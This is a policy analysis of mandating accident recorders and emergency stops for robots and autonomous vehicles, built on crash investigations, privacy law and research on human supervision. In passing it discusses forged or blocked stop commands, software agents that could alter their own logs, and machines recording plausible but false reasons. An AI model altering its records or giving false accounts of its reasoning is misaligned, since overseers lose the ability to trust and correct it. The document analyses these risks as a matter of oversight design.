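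A recorder can help here only if it records the machine as well as the person. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, video from inside the car showed the safety driver looking down just before the impact. Coverage soon focused on her, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking had been off while Uber's software was driving. When Elish wrote, the driver was the one who might face a manslaughter charge.

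To reduce the risk that operators are blamed unfairly, a mandate could require the recorder to store what the machine detected, what it showed the operator, and how much time the operator had. The law could also state that failing to press a stop is not in itself negligence. Neither measure would control press coverage, so some of Elish's objection applies to any compulsory stop. How much is uncertain, because she analysed a few prominent accidents and mainly American perceptions of blame, and did not try to measure how often operators are blamed unfairly.

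### Recording people

A recording that could clear an operator also reveals how that person behaved. American law deals with this mainly by deciding who owns the data. U.S. Congress' *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015) makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner, or of the lessee if someone leases it. Other people may obtain the data only under one of five exceptions, according to the National Law Review:

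- a court or an administrative authority authorises it;
- the owner or lessee consents;
- federal law authorises an investigation or inspection;
- medical staff need it to treat someone after a crash;
- researchers use it to study traffic safety without disclosing personal information.

Privacy campaigners wanted stronger protections than the 2015 Act provides. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate Committee Approves Modest Driver Privacy Bill* (2015) notes that the same committee had approved a stronger bill the year before. An earlier House bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *“Black Boxes” in Passenger Vehicles*, would have banned the sale of new cars unless owners could control what the recorder stored. The 2015 Act limits who may retrieve the data but does not give owners that control.

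Some states have their own rules. New York's statute, published by FindLaw, bars anyone but the owner from retrieving the data unless the owner consents, a court or other authority orders it, or another exception applies. Florida has no statute on this, but in *State v. Worsham* (2017) an appeals court upheld the exclusion of data that police had downloaded from an impounded car without a warrant. Nelson Law's *Who Owns Your Black Box Data?* interprets the case as allowing only the owner to access the data.

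The Act's ownership rule protects drivers only if they own the car. If an employee crashes a company van, the data belong to the employer, so the Workplace Privacy Report advises companies that monitor their vehicles to review the Act. A robotaxi passenger does not own the data either. The Act also uses NHTSA's definition of an event data recorder, which excludes sound and video, so the ownership rule does not cover a car's camera footage. The Act does not apply to care robots or warehouse robots.

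The EU relies less on ownership. Its General Safety Regulation reserves anonymised recorder data for authorities that study accidents, and it requires car recorders to operate as a closed system and protect the data against manipulation. Nobody may deactivate the recorder. These limits protect an employee from a curious employer better than the American rule does, but they make the data less useful to a driver who wants to prove what happened. The regulation also requires systems that monitor drivers for drowsiness or distraction to delete their data immediately after processing, which removes some of the best evidence of whether a driver was paying attention.

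Robots in homes raise a larger problem because they have more sensors and can move from room to room. Perlo and colleagues warn that these robots can collect far more information than fixed cameras and microphones do, including information about people who never agreed to it. A robot that saved one camera image every ten seconds, the fastest rate the draft standard for social robots suggests, would store 8,640 images a day, and some would probably show visitors, children or someone getting dressed.

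Supporters of recorders reply that the robot needs its cameras anyway, so a mandate affects which data it stores more than which data it captures. They can also point to several ways to limit the intrusion.

A short buffer is the simplest way to protect privacy. NHTSA pointed to the one in car recorders when a commenter worried about privacy, and added that its rule requires no personally identifiable data. A home robot with a 30-second buffer would hold about three camera images. But a short buffer loses evidence when nobody notices an accident until later, as happened with the Air Canada cockpit recording. In the invented case of Rose, investigators needed a 24-hour record of connection failures to explain why her robot didn't call for help. The recorder could therefore keep sensitive data for seconds and technical data, such as network faults and motor commands, for days.

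Storing the data on the device instead of the manufacturer's servers also helps keep it private, since nobody can search a whole fleet's recordings at once. The robot could still disclose the recordings if its own software can read them. Perlo and colleagues report that commercial robots have revealed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. Winfield and Jirotka's proposed one-way connection would keep the robot from disclosing its recordings, because its software could write to the recorder but not read from it.

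Hardware can also enforce access rules. The IEEE standard for automated vehicles uses encrypted digital keys to restrict the data to the owner and anyone with a legal exception. A similar lock on a care robot could release a recording only when the person recorded consents or a court issues a warrant.

Even good access rules would leave some intrusion, because investigators could demand recordings that might not otherwise exist, and visitors have no say in whether a robot records them. Requiring continuous sound and video recording in people's homes would therefore be objectionable. The objection is much weaker against a requirement to store motor commands, faults, software versions and who was in control.

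### The stop as a target

In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious software, later named Triton, on its safety controllers. These computers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The attack was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Nobody was injured, but anyone who controls such devices could cause a shutdown or, worse, prevent one during an emergency.

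An attacker can block an autonomous machine's remote stop command, leaving people to rely on a stop that doesn't work, or forge the command and halt the machine wherever it is. False stops can also happen without hacking. Perez notes that anyone can press an escalator's stop button without cause, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

Designers can make an emergency stop harder to block by accepting a greater risk that someone will trigger it maliciously. A vandal who cut the wire in the 1873 mill circuit could stop the mill but could not prevent it from stopping. A radio link can work the same way if the machine stops whenever it loses the signal, but then anyone who jams the signal can stop the machine. Similarly, someone who disabled the supervisory function that the EU requires for self-driving forklifts could bring a warehouse to a halt. That risk may be acceptable for a forklift, but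 it is much less acceptable for a drone over a crowd, since losing the link may force the drone to descend.

Authentication, a check on who is giving the command, makes forgery harder but slows legitimate stops, and it can fail when someone forgets a password or the network goes down. ISO's single-action rule leaves no room for a login, and the child in Perez's hypothetical kitchen fire would have no account.

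Separating the local stop from the remote stop can meet both requirements. A physical button on the machine needs no authentication, because anyone misusing it has to be there and can stop only that machine. The button should act through a circuit that the machine's software and network connection can't alter. A remote command can reach a whole fleet, so it needs strong authentication. It should only be able to move a machine to its safe state, never restart it or disable the local button. If 3,000 delivery robots share one control system, stopping all of them could also require a second person's approval.

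Security is a good argument against requiring every machine to have a remote stop, particularly one that needs a new network connection, but a weak argument against requiring a local button. A remote stop adds less risk to the many robots that already receive software updates and instructions over a network, because an attacker who controls those can already do more than stop the machine. Nobody can reach a button on a drone in flight, so requiring an emergency stop on drones means accepting some risk of a forged or blocked command.

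### What the devices cost

The most detailed cost estimates are for cars. They cover the longer recordings that NHTSA now requires of manufacturers who fit recorders, not the cost of installing recorders from scratch. NHTSA estimates that the upgrade costs $0.87 a vehicle if only the software changes and $2.20 if the hardware changes too, or between $13.26 million and $33.52 million a year across the industry in 2022 dollars.

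The Alliance for Automotive Innovation estimated costs of $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. With 17 manufacturers and 16.4 million vehicles a year, the total would be about $231 million in the first year and $89 million each year after that.

Part of the disagreement is about data that manufacturers choose to record beyond what the rule requires. It requires only speed, throttle and brake readings before a crash, and storing these for the longer period takes about 570 extra bytes per crash. General Motors said its memory requirement would rise from about 720 to 8,260 bytes, because it records 46 types of pre-crash data and prefers to sample them all at the same rate. NHTSA replied that the rule doesn't require this. But it accepted that it had underestimated the cost of hardware changes, which it had originally called negligible.

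NHTSA estimated the rule's cost but could not estimate how many lives the longer recordings would save. At the US Department of Transportation's 2022 value of about $12.5 million per death prevented, the rule would pay for itself by preventing between one and three deaths a year on NHTSA's figures, or about seven on the industry's figures for later years. Nearly 41,000 people died on US roads in 2023. This comparison doesn't prove that better data will save anyone, but the cost is small enough that even a minor improvement in car design could justify it.

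Small manufacturers would pay more per car because they spread development costs over fewer sales. If a company making 5,000 cars a year spent $8.4 million on development and recovered it in one year, the cost would be $1,680 a car. For a manufacturer of the average size in the industry's estimate, it would be less than $9. The first figure is likely too high, since a small company probably has fewer models to redesign, but its cost per car would still be higher. Manufacturers that sell fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year in the United States get some relief from a later deadline of 2032, and NHTSA certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses.

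These figures are a poor guide to robots. A car's recorder usually shares a processor and memory with the air bag computer, so most of the hardware is already there, but a small robot may have no equivalent. Simple records take up little space. A care robot that stored a 500-byte entry every two seconds would produce about 22 megabytes a day. Crash-resistant memory, safety testing and staff to answer data requests would probably cost far more than the storage.

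Volunteer projects would find those continuing duties especially hard to meet. The draft standard for social robots requires the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, but a group that publishes free designs may not know who has built one. A workable rule could place the duty on whoever sells or operates the finished robot and exempt prototypes that stay in a laboratory. It could also provide for free recording software and a test that small companies can run themselves. These measures would answer most of the cost objection. But however the rule was drafted, a crashproof recorder would be a waste of money for a company whose only product is cheap and low-risk, such as a robot vacuum cleaner.

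The American experience with cars also suggests that a mandate may be unnecessary. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory, when it estimated that about 92 per cent of model year 2010 light vehicles already had some recording ability. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new light vehicles had recorders by then.

The federal standard still mattered because it made the recordings comparable and readable. Manufacturers can also reverse voluntary adoption, as the industry's warning about disabled recorders showed. Regulators could therefore set a format for robot recorders now and require them only for kinds of robot that can seriously injure people and whose manufacturers don't install them voluntarily.

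## Whether recordings show why an accident happened

Supporters of a mandate believe that investigators can use recorder data to explain accidents. If they can't, even a recorder that costs a few dollars is a waste of money. Three American crashes test that belief well, because each car recorded far more than the speed and braking data that US rules cover. In the first, an independent agency received everything it asked for. In the second, regulators did not at first see the most important data. In the third, the manufacturer said it did not have the data.

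### Tempe, 2018

The best evidence for recorders comes from the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The pedestrian, a woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated, and Uber gave it data covering the whole 39-minute drive and played back what the sensors had detected. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses this information to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

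| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label the software gave the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
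| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
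| 0.02 | 63 | None recorded | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so she kept reappearing in the data as a new, stationary object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², and increases in braking to 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it rechecked the hazard or she took over. If the crash was still unavoidable afterwards, it slowed the car only gradually.

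With this record, an investigator can work out which fault mattered most. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own braking limits, so it could have stopped in time if the software had made a correct prediction at that moment. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid the crash.

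Uber had supplied the data, so the NTSB needed a way to check it. The car's Volvo control modules had stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their readings agreed with Uber's. Volvo also simulated the crash with its automatic braking, which Uber's software had switched off. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

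The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone. That finding came from a camera facing into the car, not from the driving data. She looked down at the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the video showed her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the console, and the tablet had logged no touches for the last 19 minutes.

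Other parts of the explanation were not in any recording. Uber told investigators that it had suppressed braking because it feared false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which it learned about by examining the company. One recording, the video from the front of the car, was misleading. Investigators returned at the same time of night and found that the road was much brighter than it looked in the video. Anyone judging the operator from that video alone would have underestimated her chance of seeing the woman.

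### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their reports into one timeline.

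The taxi hit the woman at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel, stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again at 1.83 seconds. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition. The taxi dragged the woman underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. One wheel began to spin against her body, the software detected that the car was not moving properly, and the taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

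The taxi's left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither identified nor tracked them. Koopman also used the data to challenge Cruise's account that a human driver had caused a crash nobody could have foreseen. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the taxi's predictions for the other car and the woman were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. The taxi could still have avoided her if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it sent the brake command about half a second later.

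Cruise had good evidence within hours of the crash, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Within three minutes, the taxi had sent remote staff a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. An engineer had already worked out from other data that the taxi had dragged the woman, and told colleagues at 3:45. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials that day.

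Cruise's staff intended to play the full video in the briefings without explaining it, and they did not mention the dragging unless someone asked. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. City officials saw all of it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy that afternoon, but later announced that two of Cruise's written reports left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. An official at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, declared that the commission received the full video on 19 October in answer to a formal request, and that Cruise had not offered it earlier. Cruise's employees dispute this.

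Three authorities imposed financial penalties:

- The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, its maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).
- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and Cruise amended four crash reports.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false record and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, as U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out.

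Cruise's penalties come to about $2.1 million. It paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Losing its permits did far more damage. Its chief executive resigned and it cut 24 per cent of its staff. The power to withdraw a permit probably gives a company a stronger reason to be candid than fines of this size.

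The utilities commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, so the most detailed public account comes from reports by firms that Cruise hired. One of them, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that General Motors was also the firm's client and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

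Engineers could time the taxi's second movement to a hundredth of a second, but a forensic review could not establish which video Cruise's staff had played for the motor vehicle department.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, then struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuit blamed a defect in the car's Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. After a crash, such a car packs its data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot and sends it to the company, whose engineers can make a video showing what the car detected and what its software commanded. This system is close to the robot black box that Winfield and Jirotka proposed.

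The plaintiffs first asked for this data in May 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla searched its servers using its two usual identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot. The experts also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so the company had held it throughout.

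At the time, Tesla's cars routinely uploaded their crash data and then marked their own copies for deletion, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which cites the Washington Post. According to FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), which quotes the same newspaper, a hacker known as greentheonly met the plaintiffs' lawyers, opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents on his laptop and found the data within minutes.

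The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that the company had been negligent but had not wilfully withheld the data. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, partly because the plaintiffs had all the data three months before the trial, but she ordered the company to pay their costs for obtaining and testing it. A jury later awarded the plaintiffs $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that they had earlier offered to settle for $60 million. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict and refused a new trial, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*.

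Electrek reports that in October 2025 a judge in a separate Florida lawsuit, over another death, found that Tesla had breached two court orders to hand over evidence, either wilfully or with deliberate disregard.

The recovered data did not settle why the Key Largo crash happened. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's logs would prove the car's radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. Even if it had, the jury still had to decide whether a properly designed car would have stopped, which no recording can establish. The two sides disputed that question at trial, and Tesla's data gave the jury better evidence for deciding it.

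### Recording an action and explaining it

The NTSB could explain Uber's wrong predictions because engineers had written the rule that discarded old positions, and anyone with the design documents could compare that rule with the log. A prediction that a neural network learned to make from examples is much harder to explain. As the woman in San Francisco crossed the taxi's lane, before the other car hit her, the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A recorder can store that prediction and the sensor readings behind it. But the network turned those readings into that prediction using a very large number of learned numerical settings, and storing them all would not make them intelligible.

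Investigators can still get closer to a cause by experiment. They can feed the recorded scene to a copy of the network, change one thing at a time, such as the woman's walking speed, and see when the prediction changes. This requires the raw sensor data and the exact version of the software, not just a log of decisions.

Another approach is to have the machine record its reasons. Temel tested this on a simulated warehouse robot. When the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, its log gave the collision risk as 0.70 and noted that the robot would only have slowed if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. Temel counts a decision *d* as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale:

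DR(*d*) = [action in log] × [alternatives in log] × [rationale in log]

Each bracket is 1 if the item is present and 0 if not, so a decision scores 1 only if all three are present. Temel reports that 98.1 per cent of 500 simulated decisions passed, but also that 23 failed, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent. The formula measures only whether the log contains a reason, so a robot that always stored a plausible but false one would score 100 per cent.

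The note about 2 metres is more useful than the score because an investigator can test it by rerunning the scene with the worker at 2.5 metres. If the robot still stops abruptly, the recorded reason was wrong or incomplete.

The same caution applies when a language model controls a machine and writes out its reasoning before it acts, because it might have chosen the same action whatever it wrote. An investigator should treat the written reasoning as a good source of leads that need checking. One check is to remove or alter the stated reason, run the model again and see whether its action changes. Earlier researchers found a related problem with attention weights, which indicate how heavily a network weighted each part of its input, but often don't match what caused the output. Temel discusses this problem and warns that in safety-critical uses unreliable explanations may be worse than none.

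### Staged robot accidents

For robots in homes, the best available test is to stage an accident. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues designed one for the ethical black box in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020). It takes place in a furnished flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and follows a story close to the invented case of Rose. An actor plays the robot's 85-year-old user, a volunteer plays the neighbour who finds her, and a healthcare professional plays the paramedic. Neither the neighbour nor the paramedic knows in advance what the accident will be, and both write down what they saw.

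The researchers then give the recorder's data and the two statements to outside investigators with expertise in accident investigation, assistive robots and supported housing. The investigators have one day to report what they think happened and why, while the researchers film them. The recorder's contents were still under discussion, but were likely to include video, voice recordings, the robot's internal state and readings from sensors around the flat.

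Winkle and colleagues published this study as a plan, without results, so it is not yet evidence that a robot's recorder works. Its great advantage is that the people who stage an accident know the true cause and can check the investigators' answer. But the investigators receive the recording and the witness statements together, so if they found the right cause, nobody could tell whether the statements alone would have been enough.

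### Evidence from software and from groups of machines

Software agents leave different evidence from cars, and some of it disappears almost immediately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators should collect whatever will disappear first. This includes the context window, which is the text available to the model when it acted, and the temporary values inside the network. Firms don't usually save either of these.

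Repeating the event is also difficult. A model may respond differently to the same input. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment in 3 of every 100 runs, an investigator who reruns the case once has a 97 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The provider may also update the model without telling anyone, so an investigator who tests it a month later may be testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version of a model was running as an unsolved problem. The UN's lane keeping regulation already requires car manufacturers to make that possible.

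When several machines act together, investigators must also decide which action mattered. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a warehouse in which a planning program directs a self-driving vehicle, the vehicle hands a crate to a robot arm, and a checking program can order a halt. If someone gets hurt, every supplier has a reason to blame the others. Du and Chen argue that ordinary logs can't settle the dispute because developers built them for finding bugs. The logs don't prove who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. On one existing benchmark, the best methods that use a language model to judge a log named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent.

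Audita has each agent sign its messages with a cryptographic key and cite the earlier messages it was acting on. The messages go into a record that nobody can change without leaving a trace. After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the accident and looks for the smallest change to the remaining ones that would have prevented it. It then reruns the events with that change to check. Each cause gets a degree of responsibility:

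ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of commands that must change and |W| is the number of other commands the calculation must hold fixed. Suppose two controllers each order an oven to overheat, and either order alone would have ruined the batch. Removing one order would not save the batch, so the smallest change that does removes both, and each controller gets a degree of one half. A method limited to a single culprit would have to pick one of them arbitrarily. Audita can also assign responsibility to a supervisor who should have ordered a halt and didn't.

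On arithmetic problems that groups of language models solved together, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of a language model acting as judge. Audita also assigned responsibility correctly in accident scenarios that Du and Chen had modelled on public records of robot accidents, though they had decided the correct answers themselves. These laboratory results are encouraging, but they come from the system's own designers.

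Audita's guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that investigators can rerun the system exactly. A real warehouse could easily break these assumptions. For example, a robot that leaves a pallet in an aisle affects the next robot without sending any message. Even on the owner's own hardware, an exact rerun requires processing one request at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several together changes how the computer rounds its arithmetic. If another company hosts the model, Audita has to repeat the run many times and report a statistical result. Even when everything works, Audita identifies the command that mattered without explaining why the agent gave it.

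### What makes a recording useful

Of the conditions that help recordings show why an accident happened, an independent investigator has the strongest support from the three crashes. In Tempe, the NTSB could check Uber's data against Volvo's, the operator's story against the tablet, and the video against the road. The law may also have made cooperation easier, because it bars the use of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. A company's own investigation can still be useful if it is published in enough detail, as Koopman showed by drawing safety lessons from reports that excluded safety engineering from their scope. But his readers have to trust that the passages redacted from Exponent's report would not change the conclusions.

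Guaranteed access matters nearly as much, and it needs a deadline and clear rules about who keeps the machine. After the San Francisco crash, police let Cruise take the taxi back to its premises instead of impounding it, in return for a copy of the 14-second video, which stopped before the dragging. The full video existed less than five hours after the crash, so Cruise could have met a rule requiring a complete copy within 24 hours. The rule should also require the company to describe in writing what the recording contains, since officials can overlook something in a 45-second video with nine separate pictures.

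A common format would have made less difference in these cases, because the NTSB relied on a playback that Uber prepared and the Florida plaintiffs hired experts. Most accident victims could not afford to hire experts. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that Koopman told an audience that Tesla's cars also keep a fuller set of data on a memory card behind the dashboard, but in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract. A standard format would help most in ordinary accidents, where the damages would not cover the cost of extracting the data.

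Records need protection against different risks in cars and software agents. Neither investigators nor the court found that the car had altered its own record in any of the three cases. The danger in Florida was routine deletion, and a copy held by someone other than Tesla would have avoided the dispute. A software agent that can edit files could change its own log, by accident or on an attacker's instructions. The one-way connection that Winfield and Jirotka proposed is therefore much more important for software agents, and so is a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to forge than the simple checksum in the draft standard for social robots.

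### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could answer much of the question by adding comparison groups to the Bristol experiment. They might stage ten robot accidents with known causes and give each one to four separate panels. The first panel would get only the witness statements and the scene. The second would also get a basic recording of motor commands, faults, software version and who was in control. The third would also get the sensor data and the machine's predictions, and the fourth would get everything, including the machine's stated reasons. The researchers would count how often each type of panel named the true cause, and how often it confidently named a false one.

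If the basic recording did as well as the full one, a law could require only the basic one and avoid most of the intrusion on people's privacy. If panels with no recording did just as well, there would be little case for requiring a recorder on that kind of robot. Some of the staged robots should store false reasons for their actions. If the fourth panel then did worse than the third, regulators would have good reason to keep machine-written explanations out of the required record until someone can verify them.

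Researchers can't learn from staged accidents whether finding a cause prevents the next accident. To find out, they would need a public register of serious robot accidents that lists whether a recording existed, whether an outside investigator obtained it, what cause the investigator found, and whether the manufacturer changed the machine. After several years, they could compare repeat accidents among similar machines with and without recorders. They would also need to know how many machines of each kind were in use, because ten accidents among 1,000 robots imply a much higher risk than ten among 100,000.

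## Whether a person can stop the machine in time

Investigators can read a recording months after an accident, but an emergency stop has to work while the accident is happening. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to intervene and operate the control, and then the machine has to come to rest. ISO's standard makes the control quick to operate but can do little to help a person notice and decide faster.

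### How far the machine travels

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, with an employee in the driver's seat. If she needs 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard, decide to brake and press the pedal, the car covers about 21 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres more. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. Here it comes to about 35 metres. If she works in a control room instead, and the picture and her command together take half a second to travel, the car covers another 7 metres.

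| Speed | Human delay, 1.5 s | Remote link, 0.5 s | Braking at 7 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h (pavement robot) | 2.5 m | 0.8 m | 0.2 m | 3.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 4 m | 5 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 7 m | 14 m | 42 m |
| 130 km/h | 54 m | 18 m | 93 m | 165 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distances travelled during the employee's reaction and the link delay grow in proportion to it. At 50 km/h, those two distances make up two thirds of the total. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead of the car, the car hits her at full speed 1.1 seconds later, before the employee has touched the pedal. A pavement robot supervised by the same employee would stop more than 11 metres short of her.

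The 1.5 seconds also applies only if the employee is already watching the road and understands what she sees, which is optimistic for someone monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

### Noticing

Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s established that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, report that most of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, comes in the first 15 minutes. The likely causes they describe are that holding attention on an undemanding task is tiring and that a bored mind wanders. They cite a partly automated car whose driver had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, that is about once every two and a half to four hours, long after the decline has set in.

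*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes an experiment in which people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes with nothing to do but watch for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they noticed. They also found the job demanding and stressful. The size of the effect varies between experiments. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15 per cent drop in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work, whereas participants in *Mind the road* showed no overall decline in a hazard detection task, only a slight slowing while automation was driving. The decline is well established in laboratory tasks, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how many metres it adds to the stopping distance when a paid supervisor is watching a real vehicle.

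Reliable machines make the problem worse, because operators watch them less. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), this complacency affects experts as well as novices and is hard to reduce through training. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that even after noticing a problem, an operator who has been monitoring passively needs time to work out what the system is doing before she can intervene.

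A recent failure may sharpen attention, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised software agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they offer little support for the idea that an occasional alarm will keep a supervisor alert all day.

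*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the supervisor gathers cues until they justify acting. On this view, the time between the first cue and the failure limits what any supervisor can do. Even a bored supervisor has a good chance of stopping a warehouse robot whose battery overheats for ten minutes before it catches fire, but an alert one has almost no chance of stopping a robot arm that swings without warning. A rule that only requires a supervisor to be present would treat the two robots the same way.

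### Taking over from a machine

The best measurements of how long a person takes to intervene come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the start of the dangerous event, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Across 520 combinations of conditions, the mean times averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, and would need about 52 metres in total to stop.

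The standard deviation measures how much the averages differ between conditions, which is less than how much individual people differ. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, in which individual drivers' times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
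| High urgency (usually 8 seconds or less to a collision) | 2.25 s | 31 m |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s | 42 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 55 m |
| No device in the hand | 2.54 s | 35 m |
| Device in the hand | 3.61 s | 50 m |

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow average can simply mean that they checked their mirrors first. Holding a phone or tablet is a more serious problem. In experiments that directly compared drivers with and without a device in hand, holding one added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, or about 18 metres of travel at 50 km/h. Participants were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This suggests that many experiments underestimate how long drivers would take in a real emergency, which usually comes without practice.

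The studies have other features that make their averages a poor basis for a safety rule. Only five of the 129 used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that times on the road can differ substantially from those in a simulator. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues stress that collisions come from the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to recommend a safe time budget.

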